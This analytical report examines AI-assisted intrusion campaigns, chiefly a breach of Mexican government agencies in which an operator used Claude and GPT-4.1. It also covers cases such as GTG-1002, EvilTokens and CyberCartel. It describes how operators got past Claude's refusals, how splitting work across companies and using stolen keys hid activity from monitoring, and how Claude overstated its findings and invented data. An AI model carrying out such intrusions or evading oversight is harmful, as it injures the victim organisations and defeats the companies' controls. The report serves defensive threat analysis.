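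An AI agent got into one network but could go no further. Trend Micro attributed this to the victim's "strong security configurations" and wrote that agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations". The operator also tried to reach the Monterrey utility's industrial equipment but could not get past a login page.

Trend Micro doesn't say how many such failures there were, or whether they came from the Mexican campaign or the Brazilian one. It may also have judged those defences strong partly because the attacks failed. In that case, the finding would be weak evidence of which measures work. Portnox likewise writes that the organisations with standard protections were the hardest to breach, but it names none of them.

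The agencies' security failures help show how much the AI contributed. Claude seems to have helped the operator find and use existing weaknesses faster, and in more places at once, rather than providing a new kind of attack that good configuration would probably not have stopped. Without Claude, the same agencies would still have been vulnerable, but one person would probably have had time to break into fewer of them, or to explore only a small part of each network.

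Neglected systems are more dangerous than they used to be. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) named small and poorly funded operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government as especially exposed. He argued that skilled attackers may not have considered them worth the effort before, but that automation is changing that. Several of the Mexican victims were bodies of this kind, including the water utility and Mexico City's health department.

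### Why didn't the victims notice?

Check Point Research wrote that attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring exposed every operation in its May digest, and that the victims' own controls exposed none. It concluded that commands run by AI resemble skilled human work closely enough to get past "current behavioral controls". These are security tools that look for suspicious activity, such as an account logging in to dozens of servers it has never used before.

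Check Point could be right, although it describes no test of such tools on AI-run commands. Claude used established techniques and adjusted them to each machine, much as an experienced attacker would. It also often worked with real login details, which make an intruder look like staff. Trend Micro points out that scripts an agent writes for a single job differ each time, so they often don't match any known signature. The operator apparently still considered security software a danger, since one of Claude's tasks was to check whether a machine was running any.

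The digest discusses four operations in some detail, and they vary in how well they support the claim.

| Operation | How it came to light | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican breach | The operator left records exposed online | Ran commands on victims' machines |
| GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese espionage campaign | Anthropic's monitoring | Ran commands on victims' machines |
| Bissa Scanner | Researchers found an exposed server | Helped maintain the scanner and choose valuable victims |
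| EvilTokens | The security company Sekoia disclosed it; its makers had also advertised it | Sorted stolen email and wrote fraudulent messages |

AI ran commands inside victims' networks in only two of these cases. Bissa Scanner and EvilTokens were not among them, so they provide little evidence about whether monitoring tools can recognise such commands. EvilTokens also doesn't clearly fit Check Point's account that the operations came to light through their operators' mistakes, because its sellers advertised it deliberately.

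The bigger problem is that Check Point's sample would leave out attacks that victims stopped by themselves, even if there were many of them. An agency that catches an intruder usually sees the commands but not what wrote them, so it would probably record an ordinary break-in. The attacker's own files or an AI company's records are much more likely to reveal the AI's part. Check Point partly recognises this when it says that attacks without such mistakes "remain unclassified", but it doesn't consider what that means for its claim about victims' defences.

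One possible counter-example comes from April 2026, when Unit 42 watched an attacker at a transport organisation repeatedly fail to copy sensitive files and revise a series of numbered scripts. Unit 42 traced the attacker's servers from the victim's machine. It doesn't say what first drew attention to the machine, and it published its findings after the digest. The activity was also clumsy and repetitive, the kind of behaviour monitoring tools should be able to notice.

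The Mexican campaign may be a partial exception. Trend Micro writes that it observed the campaign "beginning in late 2025" and found the exposed server during its investigation. If that investigation began with an alert from a customer's network, a victim's controls had detected something. This breach may also have been among those that Mexican officials said they were investigating in December.

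Check Point also argues that defences built for the pace of human attackers can't cope with AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI and human attackers look alike, because if AI works at an inhuman speed, defenders could detect it by that speed. In the Mexican case, Claude's 5,317 commands averaged about 109 a day over seven weeks, which a busy administrator could type by hand. They may have come in short bursts that would look less human, but Gambit's published totals don't show whether they did.

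The digest is good evidence that some AI-assisted attackers can stay undetected for weeks, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason. The Mexican agencies may have had little monitoring, in which case a person typing the same commands would also have gone unnoticed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic said it disrupted the activity, banned the accounts involved and used examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, according to Claims Journal. It added that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its newest models, included "probes" that could disrupt misuse. These probes are detectors that look for signs of harmful use while a model is working. OpenAI also banned the operator's accounts.

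The new probes came too late for most of this breach, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, more than a month after the first break-ins. In its statement, as reported, Anthropic didn't say whether the probes would have stopped the operator, who could perhaps have chosen an older model. Anthropic later wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which it says have additional safeguards. That is encouraging, but some misuse may have gone undetected.

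Account monitoring seems to have been a larger failure than the refusals. A refusal stops one request, after which the user can try again or start a new session. Only the company can connect weeks of requests from the same account and close the account. Claude's first refusals delayed the operator by only about 40 minutes, and the campaign then continued for weeks.

A company can't ban everyone whose requests Claude refuses, because professional security testers often make similar requests. But the operator kept using Claude against real government systems across 34 sessions, and that pattern should have been easier to recognise than any single request.

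Bans have limits too, because an attacker can open another account or use an API key stolen from a legitimate customer. Anthropic describes a campaign against European political organisations that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and notes that such activity appears to come from the keys' owners. There is no public evidence that the operator in Mexico did this.

### Did either company notice before Gambit?

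Neither company said it had noticed the operator before Gambit got in touch. Anthropic's statement, as Claims Journal paraphrases it, begins with an investigation of Gambit's claims, and OpenAI thanked Gambit for its "outreach". In April, VPN Central's reporter found no post about the case on either company's website.

By contrast, Anthropic wrote that it had detected the GTG-1002 campaign itself in mid-September 2025 and immediately started an investigation. If it had also caught the Mexican operator, it would have had good reason to say so, particularly while journalists were asking why its safeguards had failed. Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't include the breach among its cyber cases either, although the breach took place in the period it covers. This omission is only weak evidence, because the report is a selection of notable cases.

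OpenAI's statement that it "had identified" attempts to misuse its models is more ambiguous, because it could refer to automatic refusals at the time or to a search of its records after Gambit's message.

The dates leave some doubt about both companies. The breach ended in mid-February, but Dragos says Gambit recovered the main collection of files in late February. If Anthropic first heard from Gambit after that, it is unclear what activity was left to disrupt. The operator may have been using the accounts for something else, or Gambit may have contacted Anthropic before it had recovered all the files. Anthropic may also have already banned some accounts without knowing how serious the case was. The dates of the bans and of Gambit's first message would probably settle the question, but nobody has published them.

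Most likely, neither company understood what the operator was doing until Gambit told it. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic doesn't publish overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without those figures, it's unknown how often this happens, and the cases Anthropic catches can't be compared with those it misses.

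### Did using two companies hide the attack?

Because the operator used two companies' models, neither company could see the whole operation in its own records. Anthropic would have had the live intrusion work, while OpenAI would have had the server data and GPT-4.1's reports. This may well have made the attack harder to recognise, but no published account shows that either company missed the operator for this reason.

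The explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well. The part of the operation that used Claude included attacks on government networks, and Claude identified some of the requests as malicious without any information about GPT-4.1. Claude also almost certainly wrote the program that sent the data to OpenAI, so Anthropic's records may have contained evidence of the part that used OpenAI's model.

This explanation is more convincing for OpenAI, which received technical descriptions of servers that could have looked innocent, and may have had no direct view of the break-ins. But Portnox writes that the reports scored each system on its usefulness for reaching others and included ready-to-use attack paths, much as Gambit's Curtis Simpson had said in February. If the operator's program asked for such things openly, OpenAI had enough information to be suspicious without seeing Anthropic's side. The wording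 of those requests isn't public, so it is unclear how innocent they looked.

The two companies already had a way to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose other members are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they had procedures for doing so by February 2026.

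It is unclear whether the agreement covers a case like this one. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them, but this operator used AI models to attack someone else. A company could still report how the operator got past its safeguards, because the agreement covers vulnerabilities, which include such methods. But OpenAI wouldn't necessarily know from such a report which of its users to look for. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that the agreement is voluntary and that companies need clearer guidance on what competition law allows them to share.

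Other arrangements in 2026 had different purposes. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models' abilities. In July the White House announced a group of AI developers and providers of essential services, but *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026) says the group deals with software flaws that AI finds, rather than customers who misuse AI.

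Cybersecurity Dive reports that a planned US government centre would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government on them. The centre was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), so it couldn't have helped during the breach.

Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" in the cases in its September report, but it doesn't say whether OpenAI was one of those partners. Sharing would have helped in Mexico only if one of the companies had recognised the operator first. A warning from Anthropic in late December could have led OpenAI to search for the same person, though the search might have failed if the operator had used different names or payment details with each company. As far as is publicly known, Gambit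 was the first to connect the two halves of the operation, which it could do because the operator had left the records of both exposed.

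## Have other attackers combined AI models in this way?

Other attackers have used several AI models, but no published break-in clearly combined them as in the Mexican breach. The closest case is a campaign against firewalls that ran at almost the same time, too early for its operator to have read about the Mexican breach. It is therefore weak evidence for Check Point's May 2026 claim that the method was "almost certainly being replicated elsewhere".

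A case counts as the same pattern if the attacker gave different models different stages of the work and used the output of one to direct another. A person may transfer that output, as the operator in Mexico most likely did. Having accounts with several AI companies isn't enough, since many programmers keep a few models at hand and use whichever works. The transfer is the hardest part to establish, because reports on attacks often list the models involved without describing what passed between them.

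### The Chinese espionage campaign

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese campaign it disclosed in November 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as attacking a network after surveying it, using stolen login details, and the choice of which data to take. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and attacking a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

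Anthropic estimated that people did only 10 to 20% of the work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests Claude received. At their peak, requests came several times a second, which is good evidence that software was sending them but weaker evidence of how much work people did, because someone who reads results or plans the next step outside Claude leaves little trace in Anthropic's records. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. That checking could have taken a lot of time that Anthropic couldn't see, so its estimate of the human share may be too low.

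Check Point Research says independent researchers disputed the disclosure because of the lack of technical traces. That lack is another reason to treat the percentages cautiously, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong.

Anthropic's report lends some support to Check Point Research's claim that the Mexican breach had a "similar architecture". The Chinese attackers also had Claude keep notes so it could resume later. They too divided the work, but between copies of Claude, one of which split the attack into small tasks and passed them to others. Claude also sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, a job close to GPT-4.1's in Mexico.

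Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so the GTG-1002 attackers may also have used another company's model. But no second model is known, so GTG-1002 is an earlier example of an AI agent breaking into networks, not of attackers combining two models.

### EvilTokens and Bissa Scanner

EvilTokens, the phishing service in Check Point Research's digest, does meet the definition. It uses three models in a fixed order of work:

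- Llama 3.1 8B, a small model made by Meta, reads up to 5,000 stolen emails and picks out account numbers, payment amounts, deadlines and who reports to whom.
- Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same company, combines these details and drafts fraudulent messages in the victim's writing style.
- OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translates stolen emails for criminals who can't read the original language.

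The small model's findings determine what the larger one writes about. The service's software manages this hand-over for its customers, so the process is probably more automatic than it was in Mexico.

EvilTokens bears only a limited resemblance to the Mexican breach, because none of its three models breaks into a network. Phishing pages capture the victims' access before the models run. The process also seems to run in one direction, from stolen email to fraudulent message, whereas in Mexico each newly breached server could supply more data for GPT-4.1 to analyse. EvilTokens shows that criminals have used several models in sequence, but it is weak evidence that anyone has done so in a live intrusion.

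Bissa Scanner is easier to rule out because both AI tools its operator used, Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenClaw, ran on Claude. The scanner itself did the mass break-ins, and Check Point Research reports more than 900 confirmed cases.

The operator could have added other models, because the scanner collected login keys for eight AI services, including OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Check Point Research thinks the keys were probably meant for later attacks. If so, stolen keys could let criminals combine models cheaply, but having the keys doesn't show that this operator did so.

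### A parallel case from early 2026

The closest match among break-ins took place between 11 January and 18 February 2026, when a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls, devices that control the traffic entering and leaving a network, in more than 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that the attacker used models from at least two companies "in complementary roles".

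One model wrote most of the tools, planned attacks and helped with daily operations. The attacker turned to the second model for extra plans when they needed help getting further into a particular network. Once, they gave it a full description of a victim's internal network, including working login details, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. Gambit's Curtis Simpson said the GPT-4.1 reports provided something very similar in Mexico.

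AWS didn't name the models, but The Hacker News (2026) identifies Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, among those the attacker used. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* names the same two, drawing on an independent researcher's study of more than 1,400 files from an exposed server. CyberInsider says this was apparently the same campaign. Cyber Security News (2026) explains most clearly how the attacker divided the work between them, in what it calls a "dual-model approach". It reports that DeepSeek produced attack plans from information about the victims' networks, while Claude assessed the victims' weaknesses.

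Neither AWS nor CyberInsider describes a hand-over in which Claude worked from DeepSeek's plans. CyberInsider reports that a custom program passed information about victims' networks to commercial models, including Claude and DeepSeek, so the two may have worked in parallel on the same data. The attacker had also prepared Claude to run hacking tools, so Claude may have carried out some of DeepSeek's plans, but that is a guess.

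According to AWS, the attacker often couldn't adapt the AI's plans when a victim's network didn't match them, and moved on to an easier target. In Mexico, Claude could read an error message and revise its own attempt, and a plan is much more useful to an attacker when the system carrying it out can correct it.

The firewall attacker could not have copied the Mexican breach from published accounts, because the firewall campaign began about two weeks after the first break-ins in Mexico and ended six days before Gambit published anything about them. Unless the two attackers knew each other, which nobody has suggested, they developed similar arrangements independently. This fits the digest's argument that criminals are converging on the same uses of AI better than it fits the blog post's claim about replication.

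### Cases published since May 2026

In April 2026, Trend Micro found a campaign in Brazil so similar to the Mexican one that its researchers at first suspected a connection. The attackers targeted financial organisations, and some of their scripts contained the kind of step-by-step reasoning that AI agents write as they work. Trend Micro couldn't identify the model, so it is unclear whether the attackers used more than one.

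Trend Micro allows that the overlap between the two campaigns may be a coincidence. Both relied on well-known hacking tools, and AI agents trained on much the same public material would probably recommend many of the same ones. Shared tools are therefore weaker evidence of copying, or any other link, between two attackers who use AI than between two who don't.

Attackers who set up several models don't necessarily combine them. In one case, Unit 42 found that a Chinese-speaking attacker had set up DeepSeek, Claude, an OpenAI model and four other Chinese models, but concluded that the attacker was mostly trying out the models other than DeepSeek. In a session from May 2026, DeepSeek chose the targets, looked for weaknesses and attempted the attacks without any of the others. The records for Claude contained only ten entries, mostly connection tests. The attacker may have used OpenAI's model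 to develop attack programs, but the conversations hadn't survived. The confirmed break-ins all came from attacks the person had run by hand.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse doesn't corroborate Check Point, because it describes the spread of a different technique. Anthropic writes that the operating model it documented in November 2025 has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". That refers to the GTG-1002 approach, in which software directs an AI agent through the stages of an attack, not to pairing models from different companies. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common the approach is among attackers generally.

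One of Anthropic's cases may come closer. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker's software managed several AI agents, and one of their tasks was "vetting findings from different AI models". This could mean that another model found possible weaknesses and Claude checked them before an attack, so that one model's output determined what another worked on. It could also mean that the attacker put the same question to several models and compared the answers, without dividing the work between them. Anthropic doesn't name the other models or describe what they did.

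Anthropic also found a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. An attacker who bought this access could believe they were using Claude and say so in their notes, so an attacker's own files don't always prove which models were involved.

The attacks on online retailers that Gambit studied may also match. One agent coordinated the work of another, which would fit the definition if the two ran on different models. But both could have run on the same model, since one model can power several agents, as Claude did in GTG-1002.

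### CyberXero and CyberCartel

Two cases from October 2026 attracted attention because the attackers used more than one AI system. One of the attackers, CyberXero, is a Russian-speaking criminal who breaks into websites and companies to sell the access. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) draws on an investigation by SOCRadar, which found the attacker's working files in a directory open to the internet. CyberXero has been active since at least July 2026. One automated run scanned 4,708 targets and got into the administration pages of 429 websites.

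CyberXero used Claude Code with 51 specialised agents to find targets, break in and continue the attack afterwards. On a separate server, an open-source hacking agent used a model from an unnamed AI company to prepare malicious programs and run tests. The Hacker News calls these two "independent" stages and doesn't describe them passing results to each other. That model could also have been Claude. SOCRadar had used the term "dual-AI workflow" for the Mexican breach in April, so it would probably have noticed if CyberXero had built one too.

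A group called CyberCartel is a stronger candidate. On 21 October the security start-up Straiker published *CARLIY0S*, named after a system that the group allegedly used to attack Latin American banks and payment companies. The system combined Claude, Grok from xAI, and Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes the system as a "web of AI agents".

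*Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (Noriega, 2026) describes a coordinated structure but doesn't specify which model did which job. In a web of agents, some would normally pass work to others, but these models could have been interchangeable, with the system switching to another when one was unavailable. A record of one model's results becoming another's instructions would show that the models passed work between them.

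The size of the attack is also uncertain. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* states that the group stole details from over 400 institutions, but Noriega and The Information give 400 as the number of targets. Noriega reports that Straiker found a database of 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers, but didn't name the banks. Straiker sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from attention to attacks like this one. It says Anthropic revoked a compromised login key connected with the group's access to Claude, which gives its account some outside support. Noriega points out that the accusations and the extent of the damage still need independent confirmation.

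### How many cases match?

Of the ten cases below, only one, a fraud service, meets the whole definition. One break-in campaign nearly meets it, and four other cases might, but too little is known about their models to tell.

| Attacker | When | AI involved | How the work was divided | Quality of evidence | Same pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detected September 2025 | Claude | Copies of Claude took different tasks | One AI company's records, which outsiders can't check | No second model known |
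| Bissa Scanner | From September 2025 | Claude | Claude helped run the scanner and rank victims | Good: exposed server | No |
| Firewall attacker | January to February 2026 | Claude and DeepSeek | One model did most tasks; another supplied extra plans | Good: attacker's files, studied by two sets of researchers | Nearly; hand-over not shown |
| EvilTokens | Active by April 2026 | Two Llama models and GPT-4o-mini | One extracted details, one wrote messages, one translated | Good: researchers' findings and the sellers' advertising | Yes, but for fraud |
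| Brazilian campaign | Found April 2026 | Unidentified | An AI agent did live intrusion work | Limited: scripts and malicious programs | Unknown |
| GTG-50029 | Spring 2026 | Claude and unnamed models | Agents vetted different models' findings | One AI company's brief description | Possibly |
| Chinese-speaking attacker | May 2026 | DeepSeek; others mostly on trial | DeepSeek attacked alone; the person also attacked by hand | Good: exposed session logs | No |
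| Attacker of online retailers | 2026 | Three AI agents | One coordinated; another worked on targets | Gambit's investigation | Only if the agents used different models |
| CyberXero | From July 2026 or earlier | Claude and an unnamed company's model | Two separate stages | Good: exposed working files | No hand-over reported |
| CyberCartel | Reported October 2026 | Claude, Grok and Kimi | Coordinated, but individual jobs unclear | One security company's findings | Possibly |

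The table excludes the attacks in Mexico and Ecuador that CloudSEK and Unit 42 described, because the attacker behind the Mexican government breach may also have carried them out, in which case they wouldn't be examples of someone else copying the method.

The small number of matching cases doesn't show that the arrangement is rare, because investigators usually need the attacker's own files to discover that more than one model was used. Even those files may not show whether one model's output was used to instruct another.

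Attackers could also plausibly copy the method from published accounts. AWS found that the firewall attacker's plans cited academic research on AI hacking agents, so at least one criminal, or the AI they used, was drawing on published work. Anyone could have read about the Mexican breach from late February onwards. But an attacker wouldn't need an example to copy, because passing one model's output to another is an ordinary programming technique, and ready-made hacking agents are free to download.

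Check Point's "almost certainly" is therefore reasonable if the firm meant only that some other attacker uses one model's analysis to direct another model. EvilTokens does something similar for fraud, and the firewall attacker came close during live break-ins. If Check Point meant that others have copied the Mexican operator, it had no example in May 2026, and no case published since then provides one.
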